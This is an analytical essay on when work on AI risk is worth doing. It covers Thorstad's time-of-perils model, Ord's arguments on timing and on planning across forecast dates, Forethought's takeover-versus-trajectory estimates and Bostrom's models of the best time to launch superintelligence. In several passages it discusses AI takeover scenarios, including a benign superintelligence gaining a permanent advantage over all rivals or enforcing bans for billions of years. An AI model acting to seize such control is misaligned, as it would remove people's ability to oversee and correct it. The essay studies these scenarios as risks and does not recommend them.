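Longtermists think we should be especially concerned with how the long-run future goes, so they have tried hard to show that present actions can have lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, base much of their case on influencing which "persistent state" the world enters. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate the idea with a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. Nobody can predict where it will roll next, but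 if it drops into the hole, it will stay there. Changing its chance of dropping in therefore has a predictable effect on where it will be much later. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that the world could enter some persistent states quite soon, so influencing them does not require forecasting the far future.

Extinction is the clearest example of a very long-lasting outcome. Greaves and colleagues think advanced AI could create others, because AI systems may make important decisions for governments and can outlast the machines they run on by being copied. Making these systems more likely to have the right values could therefore have very long-lasting effects.

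Some outcomes would be permanent once reached, which is a good answer to the doubt about whether anything lasts. Industrialisation offered no obvious outcome of this kind, but an AI that killed everyone would be one. The answer is weaker for values, since people disagree about which ones they would want to last, and values may drift anyway. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets a stricter test, requiring that an effect could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how valuable we expect that civilisation to be.

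Greaves and colleagues then estimate the stakes. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, that would equal saving a billion lives. A £10,000 donation would then save the equivalent of 10,000 lives, compared with about four if it went to the best short-term charities.

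The 0.001 is an assumed value for the leverage that Garfinkel wanted evidence of, and the true value might even be negative. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example of an organisation working to align AI with the right values. OpenAI has since become a leading competitor in the race to build more capable AI, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether it has made the world safer. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

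The 100 trillion also depends on an assumption about risk. If the risk of extinction were always one in a million per century, humanity's chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, would be about 1 in 22,000, far below 0.1%. So the estimate requires a reasonable chance that the risk falls to almost zero and stays there.

### What one safe century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens if the danger stays high instead. He starts from a model by Toby Ord, which assumes that every century people survive has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

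Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, people survive this century, gain v, and then face a future that is again worth V. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. Summing each century's value times the chance of surviving it, v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, gives the same result.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely but leaves later risks unchanged. People are then certain to receive v, and afterwards they face the same future as before, worth V. The total rises from V to v + V, so the gain is exactly v.

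At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or 4v, and removing this century's risk raises that to 5v. At a risk of 0.1%, removing this century's risk raises the value from 999v to 1,000v. The gain is v in both cases because a higher risk per century also makes the future worth less, and a fifth of 5v is the same as a thousandth of 1,000v.

Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less if the risk is high in every century. Going from 20% to 19% adds 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% adds 0.5v. Even reducing the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds only five ninths of v. Thorstad also considers a future that improves with time. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times as much, removing this century's risk adds 5v when the risk is 20% and 500v when it is 0.2%.

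If the risk of extinction stays constant, extinction is certain in the long run. But this weakens the argument that preventing catastrophe now is overwhelmingly important, because people who survive this century will face the same danger in the next.

But v is the value of a whole century of human life, so a 20% chance of losing everyone alive would justify enormous efforts even if we ignored the far future. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing such risks is *astronomically* more important than, say, reducing poverty. In his example, an action lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. His model values that action at a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

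### A danger that ends

The astronomical claim becomes plausible again if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, and that the future after the dangerous period is worth S. Removing this century's risk then adds

v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

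The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The second is the greater chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, the formula gives these results:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
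| 5 centuries | 9v | 83v | 820v |
| 10 centuries | 4v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 centuries | 1.3v | 4v | 30v |
| 50 centuries | 1v | 1v | 1v |

Thorstad's own table is for removing a tenth of the risk, so its figures are a tenth of these. (His text gives 160 centuries for a case that his table correctly puts at 16.)

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

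Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Future technology will be more powerful, which suggests the risk will rise, so pessimists have to explain why it would fall. Thorstad considers several explanations that don't involve AI. People might grow wiser and more united, but a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared equally about everyone. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner implies, but governments may not spend what the model recommends, and some safety technology is dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Settling space would protect people mainly from natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk from those at 1 in 10,000 this century,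 out of a total risk of one in six.

These objections show that nobody can take a safe future for granted. They don't show that it is unlikely.

### Might AI end it?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from AI may largely be a transition risk, because people have to build the first superintelligence safely only once. It adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all rivals might remove the other dangers too. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's earlier post on the same argument, imagines AI police enforcing bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and thinks some such stable state is more likely than not.

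The reply to Thorstad doesn't depend on such confidence. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that AI then lowers it to 0.1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Removing this century's risk is worth 200v in the first case and v in the second, or about 21v on average.

Getting past the transition is not enough if other risks remain high. If AI stopped being dangerous after this century but engineered diseases and other weapons still posed a risk of 8% per century, removing this century's 20% risk would be worth only 2.5v, compared with 20v if those other risks were 1% per century.

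Some of Thorstad's critics also object that a constant risk is implausible, because a civilisation that survives many centuries was probably never in as much danger as it seemed. This is true, but it doesn't restore the urgent case. If each century is worth v, and there are even odds that the risk is 20% per century for ever or 0.1% per century for ever, removing this century's risk is worth v in either world, and so v overall. Multiplying the average risk, about 10%, by the average value of a world that survives this century, about 500v, gives 50v instead. That calculation is mistaken because it combines the danger from one possible world with the long future from another, which a commenter on Thorstad's post calls "borrowing". The urgent case depends on the same world being dangerous now and safe later.

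AI could produce such a world, but there are reasons to doubt that it will. *High risk, low reward* leaves the question aside because, Thorstad says, it raises too many issues to settle in one paper. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that AI probably won't improve itself at an accelerating rate for long, because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks appear. Recent evidence of faster AI research counts somewhat against this, though it may only reflect a one-off gain. If he is right, AI will become powerful more slowly, rivals will have time to compete, and no single system is likely to gain control of the world. Thorstad uses this point to argue against hostile AI takeover scenarios, but it applies equally to a benign AI. The hope that AI will end the dangerous period by defeating every rival therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, though a treaty might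 end that period more slowly.

Nielsen offers a different reason for doubt. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. On that view, perfectly obedient AI might prolong the time of perils. An AI that can enforce a treaty for a billion years could also enforce a dictatorship for just as long. People would then survive, but their future might be worth little.

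### If somebody else would do it in time

Even successful work may make little difference if other people would have done it anyway. If they would have produced the same safeguard three years later, working on it now adds three years of protection. Different people sometimes invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that the interval can be short when many people are pursuing the same goal.

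The value of those three years depends on the kind of risk. Suppose existing AI models pose a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and the safeguard halves it. Having it three years earlier then prevents about 1.5 percentage points of risk. With a transition risk, the value depends on when the first dangerous system arrives. The three years help only if it arrives during them, before the others would have finished, and in that case they provide the safeguard's entire effect. If the chance of that is 20%, and the safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the expected gain is 2 percentage points.

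An undated claim about AI doesn't by itself show that acting now is urgent. To know whether the time until the outcome matters, we have to compare how soon the danger will arrive with how soon other people will be ready for it, which is a claim about relative rates. Because other people have more incentive to fix faults that customers notice, working on those faults now probably gains little time, while working on hidden faults may gain a great deal.

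Thorstad raises the possibility of leaving the work to later generations, who will be better informed, richer, and perhaps free of extreme poverty. Early work can also become obsolete. Safety methods for the rule-based "expert systems" of earlier decades might be useless for modern neural networks. These were strong arguments for waiting when most people thought AGI was a century away, but if AGI arrives within ten years, it will come before a later generation can do the work.

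Greaves and colleagues suggest another way to wait: putting money in a fund until a good opportunity to spend it arises. Their example of such an opportunity is the period before advanced AI is widely deployed. For anyone who followed that advice in 2021, the time to spend may already have come.

### What the argument has to supply

Anyone who moves from "this will happen eventually" to "we should work on it now" should be able to answer these questions:

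1. **What could go differently?** Name the outcome that is still open, and the action that would change its probability. "AI will be a big deal" is not an answer.
2. **How do we know the change would be for the better?** The people who take the action should be able to say in advance why it is more likely to help than to speed up the danger.
3. **Why would it last?** If the benefits are for people alive now, it need only last for their lifetimes. If they are for distant generations, name the persistent state.
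4. **When does the danger end?** This matters only if the argument relies on a very long future. The risk then has to fall soon, and very far, in the same scenarios in which it is high today.
5. **Who else would do it, and when?** Count only the difference between doing the work now and leaving it to them.
6. **Why not later?** Waiting is reasonable if the work will get cheaper and there will still be time to finish it.

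## Choosing which work to do early and which to leave

Even when there is good reason to act on AI risk, some kinds of work are better done later, when people know more about the danger. Starting early helps with some other work because its results build on each other. How long work can safely wait depends on when advanced AI will arrive, so dates matter more here than for most arguments about whether AI is dangerous.

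### Ord's five effects

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but she would have achieved more by working later with better information.

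Course setting is better done early because a field heading the wrong way wastes effort every year until it changes direction. So is self-improvement, by which Ord means any lasting gain in ability that takes little effort to keep up, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Growth means using work now to get more work later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that growing too quickly might change the movement's values or make it collapse.

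The last effect, serial depth, comes from work whose stages must be done in order, as each floor of a skyscraper must wait for the one below. Extra workers can't shorten such a project much, so it has to start early enough to finish in time. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too soon was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If both figures use an hour of later research as the baseline, an early hour of recruiting was worth a hundred early hours of specific research. These guesses led to the career advice that people should first build the movement and work out its direction, then gather resources that suit many purposes, such as money and influence, and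 leave most specialist technical work until last.

Ord thought some early technical research was worthwhile, for instance to find out whether a risk was real or to make the subject respectable among academics. But he valued it mainly for its effect on the field's later growth and direction.

### When "long" timelines became short

The advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median respondent gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Among respondents from the field's top 100 researchers, the median date was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

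Expectations have changed so much since then that "short" and "long" timelines now mean different things. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the change in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparations should start at once because they could take decades. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought such preparations were a waste of time. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

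Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, is considered one of them because his median date for the automation of all remote work is 2045. By the older standard, his timelines would barely count as short. Someone who says "my timelines are long, so it's too early to prepare" may therefore be repeating a conclusion that was based on a very different forecast. Asking which year they expect would help reveal this. If they say 2040, the old argument for starting preparations applies.

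The shift is far from universal. A commenter on Toner's essay reported that a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, and that one answered "not in our lifetimes".

### Sorting the tasks again

The table applies Ord's effects to three lengths of time. The first is roughly what he assumed in 2014. AI would arrive in 2038 under the second and in mid-2029 under the third. The growth rates are assumptions, and no movement could keep growing by 20% a year for three decades.

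| Early work | 30 years left | 12 years left | 2½ years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement that grows by 20% a year | 237 times as large | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Savings that earn 3% a year | 2.4 times as large | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| A two-year degree | 28 years to use it | 10 years | 6 months |
| Research in five stages of a year each | Can wait 25 years | Can wait 7 years | Cannot finish |

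At 20% a year, tenfold growth takes between twelve and thirteen years. Ord's estimate of the value of early growth is therefore about right if AI arrives in 2038, but far too high if it arrives in 2029.

The case for specific research has moved the other way. Nobody could have aimed safety research at modern language models in 2014, because Google did not publish the transformer until 2017. If AI that can transform the world arrives in 2029, it will probably be a close descendant of systems that researchers can study today, so there is little reason to discount their work by nine tenths. If it arrives in 2045, developers may have replaced the present design by then, and Ord's discount could still be that large.

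So if the date is early, the order of tasks almost reverses. Specialist research comes first, and recruiting school pupils comes last. Course setting stays near the front whatever the date, because a wrong direction does damage even when time is short, but with an early date it has to be quick. A two-year strategy review would use up most of the time before 2029.

### Planning for a spread of dates

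The right order of work depends on when transformative AI arrives, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) against planning for the single most likely year. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI able to take over the world and double the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, as in his later interview with Wiblin. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years away.

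He has two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree a great deal, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume almost all the others are wrong. Second, the forecasters themselves give wide ranges, which are left out when people quote only the medians.

Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is famous for expecting AI soon. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks was 2030. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast into American presidential terms:

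| When the AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| During the present term | 28% |
| During the next term | 35% |
| During the one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who considered only the most likely presidential term would be preparing for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would summarise it as "no idea", since it allows for both next year and six presidential terms from now. That understates how informative the forecast is, but he thinks it is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

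Quoting a single year also makes the warning easier to dismiss later. If the events in *AI 2027* haven't happened by the end of 2027, many people will conclude that it was wrong about the danger, although the scenario was meant to illustrate what could happen early.

After Ord wrote, Kokotajlo moved this median about a year and a half earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), largely because AI had got better at programming faster than he expected. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published that summer, he put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

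These dates are for slightly different things. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now assume in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow it down has reason to plan on somewhat later dates. Ord is also forecasting AI that has begun to change the world, which may come later than AI that matches the experts.

Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. On these figures, the average chance that it arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 4% at first, 6 or 7% from 2029 to 2038, and under 2% after that. He suspects that if present methods haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, it may need new ideas that could take much longer. A year without transformative AI should therefore not simply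 push everyone's forecast back by a year.

### What hedging means in practice

Hedging towards early dates means giving them somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. An organisation that sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years might devote 30% or 40% of its effort to that possibility. Devoting 95% would be a bet on early arrival, because it would leave little effort for the more likely case that transformative AI does not arrive within five years.

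Ord thinks most governments, academics and civil society groups hedge far too little. He suspects people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far the other way, though he admits he can't see everything they are doing.

Ord warns politicians not to respond to uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date is most convenient, or by waiting until experts agree, which they probably won't do before it is too late for anything but a hasty reaction. In the interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he compares the problem to planning for a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it can't build defences within a year. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, in case it has time to finish them. A government might similarly decide this year who can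 order an AI company to shut down a dangerous system, and start training the inspectors it would need in 2035.

People also need plans that would work if transformative AI arrives late, when the world may be different. By 2035 the leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, and China may have a strong chip industry that American export controls encouraged it to build. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and should spend less time following daily AI news. He also advises people not to make claims that will discredit them if AI takes longer than expected. Some projects are worth doing only if there is enough time. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but he thinks it could be the most important thing to work on if transformative AI is ten years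 away.

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive reduces the value of long projects less than people tend to think. Ord once decided against writing another book because AI seemed too close, a decision he now thinks was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under the Kokotajlo forecast he discusses, it would keep roughly half. If nothing else differs, a five-year project that would otherwise do three times as much good as the best quick alternative is worth choosing in either case.

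People may still avoid such projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

None of this requires each person to prepare for every date, but Ord worries that everyone will choose the same one. An official who can influence an AI company this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it.

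### Does early AI give people more leverage?

The calculation about the book left out leverage. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the danger, so each of them may make more difference. They also know which companies and governments to deal with. Ord accepts that this makes direct work now more valuable, and that in some cases the gain is larger than the value a long project loses because it might finish too late.

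The size of this effect can change which career choice is better. The forum writer tlevin considers someone who could study for a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028, or start work immediately. The degree would make each year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work achieve as much as five years of work that is 1.4 times as effective.

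But important decisions about AI will be spread over many years. The middle column below gives rough figures for how they might be spread, which Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, endorsed. The last column multiplies the figure for the period before 2029 by three, because each person's work may count for more then, and divides the figure for the period after 2036 by three.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting for leverage |
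|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Without the weighting, the student loses 15 points by missing the first period and gains 18 (40% of the 45 points in the next two), so the degree is worth doing. With the weighting, the student would lose 44 points to gain 17, and should start work now.

The multiplier of three comes from a survey with a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong. But even with a much smaller multiplier, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times (18/15) as much as work in the following eight years. An adviser who ignores leverage could therefore easily give bad advice.

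### Forethought's two kinds of impact

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early dates have this advantage at all. Its two authors, whom its table of estimates calls Mia and Will, compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separate two ways of improving the long-run future:

- Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
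- Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70%. On a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future, suppose the future without a takeover is worth 0.27. Raising the chance to 71% adds 0.0027 to the expected value, while raising the worth of that future to 0.28 adds 0.007.

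Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the world is likely to go badly in some other way. People who say that early dates offer more leverage usually consider only how much they could reduce the risk of takeover, so Mia and Will estimated how likely a near-best future is in each case if AI does not take over. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it have been met, and Mia's figure comes first.

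| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
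| All four together | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Both give 2035 the highest value. If AI research becomes automated in 2027, they worry most that a few people will seize power while institutions have no time to respond. If it happens in 2045, they worry most that China or another authoritarian country will be in the lead.

The break-even ratio is how many times more someone must be able to reduce takeover risk in the early world to make up for its lower value. It is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, for Mia and 0.068/0.044, or about 1.54, for Will. If a researcher could cut the risk by one percentage point with a date of 2035, a date of 2027 would offer more leverage only if they could then cut it by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or more than 1.54 points on Will's.

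These ratios don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should double them, to about 2.6 and 3.1, before deciding which date to work towards.

Will's estimates are about a quarter of Mia's or less, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about whether people with good enough values will have power. Pessimism that applies equally to every date cancels out in the ratio, so this gap hardly matters here. The ratio depends only on differences between the dates, which are especially hard to estimate.

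### How far to trust the ratios

Every number in that table is a guess by one of two people. They call some of their figures "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about the last condition.

That condition is enough to change Mia's ranking. She gives a 55% chance that people will reflect and bargain well if the date is 2035, and 40% if it is 2045. If she used 40% for 2035 too, the value for 2035 would fall from 0.27 to 0.20, slightly below the 0.21 for 2027. The break-even ratio would drop from 1.29 to 0.95, so saving the early world would be better even for someone who could reduce the risk equally in both. Will's ranking would change only if his figure for 2035 fell from 41.6% to below 27%.

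Forethought also miscalculates Mia's total for 2045, giving 0.14 when her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. Correcting this lowers the ratio between 2035 and 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75 but doesn't change the order.

Mia and Will acknowledge that their result is fragile. They began by expecting the latest dates to have the highest value, and they say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their method is still useful. Anyone who claims that early dates offer more leverage should say how good they expect the future to be if their work succeeds.

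### Researchers, funders and everyone else

The advice in Forethought's note is different for three groups, and most of it depends on reasons other than the table.

Researchers and policy specialists who already know the subject should probably focus on early dates if they want to prevent a takeover. If AI research is automated soon, skilled people will be scarce because there will be no time to train more. Mia and Will find it plausible that such people can beat the break-even ratio. But they wrote in January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. That date is now about a year away, so someone who needs six months to change jobs would miss about half the remaining time.

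Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, because there are few organisations to fund and little time to start new ones. With more time, funders can support new organisations and let their investments grow. They may also be able to pay for AI workers. Once an AI can do a safety researcher's job under reliable control, funders can buy thousands of equally skilled copies, but this helps only if takeoff is slow enough to leave time for their work. Mia and Will expect takeoff to be slower if it comes later.

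People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively aim their work at the late date, 2045. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and Mia and Will think a takeover is less likely if society has longer to prepare. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% with an early date and 80% with a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more with the late date. But people who work on AI safety now have unusually good access to the leading companies, and might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Mia and Will don't know whether this access outweighs the benefit of more time.

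Some work is useful whether AI comes early or late. A research team that forms to deal with AI in 2027 can turn to other problems if AI comes later. Work meant for a later date is harder to adapt if AI comes early. A programme for school pupils can't achieve much by 2027, and neither can a campaign for a junior politician who might hold high office in fifteen years.

### A portfolio of three projects

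Suppose a funder has three equal grants to give and is considering three projects. The first tests today's AI models for hidden faults and can report within a year. The second trains new safety researchers, who will start to produce useful work in about four years. The third is basic research on a different approach to alignment. This research needs about eighteen years, though it may yield a few useful results earlier.

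The funder thinks transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2028, a 40% chance in 2035 and a 35% chance in 2045. The table shows how much good one grant to each project would do in each case, in arbitrary units. These figures are invented. They already allow for leverage, which is why testing does so much good if AI arrives in 2028.

| Project | 2028 (25%) | 2035 (40%) | 2045 (35%) | Expected value |
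|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing today's models | 12 | 4 | 1 | 4.95 |
| Training researchers | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Basic research | 0 | 2 | 20 | 7.8 |

The expected value of testing, for example, is 0.25 × 12 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 4.95. If the funder could make only one grant, it should go to basic research. But a second grant to the same project usually achieves less than the first, because the best people and ideas already have money. If each further grant to a project does half as much good as the one before, a second grant to basic research is worth 3.9, which is less than the first grant to testing. The best plan is one grant for each project, with a total expected value of 19.55.

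Compare this with planning for a single year:

- For 2028, all three grants would go to testing, with an expected value of 8.7.
- For 2035, two would go to training and one to testing, with an expected value of 15.2.
- For 2045, two would go to basic research and one to training, with an expected value of 18.5.

The last plan is nearly as good as the best one on average, but it would achieve nothing if AI arrived in 2028. The funder also can't put off the basic research until 2029 to see whether AI has come early, because the research would then finish too late to help if AI arrived in 2045.

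The funder doesn't need a precise forecast. One grant for each project remains the best plan as long as the chance of arrival in 2028 is between about 18% and 56% and the other two dates keep their relative odds. The 28% that Kokotajlo gave for the present presidential term is well inside this range.

Ord's figure of about 10% within three years is outside that range. At 10%, a second grant to basic research is worth 4.7 and the grant to testing 3.5. A funder who accepts Ord's estimate should therefore drop testing, unless they think it would do about twice as much good in 2028 as the table assumes.

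## Deciding how fast to build something thought inevitable

Even if somebody is going to build superintelligence eventually, the best date for it depends on how much safer a later launch would be and on what people would lose in the meantime. The founders of Mechanize think we should hasten what is coming anyway. Bostrom has given two nearly opposite answers about timing, 23 years apart, mainly because he counted the losses of different people each time.

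### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. He concluded that even a very long delay in reaching an advanced civilisation can be worthwhile if it makes humanity less likely to lose that future altogether. The title refers to the enormous number of lives that such a civilisation could have supported during the delay.

Suppose a successful civilisation would last until a fixed date a billion years from now, and every year of it would be equally valuable. A delay of a million years would then lose a thousandth of the total value. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% would increase the expected value by a fiftieth, so it would be worth a delay of almost 20 million years.

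On this view, a century's delay would do practically no harm. But nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended, and their deaths count for almost nothing in the calculation, which also assumes that civilisation would survive the wait.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the question but counts only people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to stop ageing, so that everybody has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

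(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out launching later, when it might be safer.

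Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, in the form of a launch risk that falls by a constant percentage each year. Let m₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the launch risk declines. People then live longest on average if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). His formula gives these waiting times:

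| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 3% | None | 4 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch makes sense if safety progress is either very slow or very fast, and the longest waits make sense at rates in between. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait and gain little from it, whereas very fast progress makes a wait of a year or two enough.

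A launch can still be dangerous after a long wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice in the model is to wait nine years and then launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because by then the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the added safety.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. When his model includes this, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also considers a policy based on regular safety tests instead of a fixed date, where developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

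### When to stop waiting

Bostrom cites a simpler model, which Binder published in 2021. It makes it easier to see why the two Bostrom papers disagree.

Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance that some other catastrophe prevents the launch. Let q(t) be the chance that a launch at time t would succeed. The chance of surviving until t is exp(−mt), so the overall chance of a successful launch is exp(−mt) × q(t). Its rate of change is exp(−mt) × (q′ − mq), where q′ is the rate at which q is rising. The overall chance therefore rises with later launch dates as long as q′/q is greater than m.

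Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the background hazard. If another year of safety work would raise that chance from 80% to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%, so waiting that year is worthwhile only if the background hazard is below 2.5%.

Now suppose the launch risk starts at r₀ and falls as r₀·exp(−st). The chance of success is one minus the risk, and it rises at s times the risk. Setting s × risk equal to m × (1 − risk) shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to m/(m + s). With r₀ at 20% and s at 10% a year, the answer varies greatly with whose survival m describes:

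| Whose survival counts | Hazard m | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of success after a 30-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| A child with 70 years to live | 1.4% | 12.5% | 5 years | 64% |
| An average person with 40 years | 2.5% | 20% | None | 47% |
| Somebody with 10 years | 10% | 50% | None | 5% |

Launching at once gives everyone in the table an 80% chance. A 30-year wait is therefore very good for civilisation but very bad for most of the people in it, even though they all agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is moving. The figures for individuals are rough because they assume a constant death rate, and a real child's death rate changes over time.

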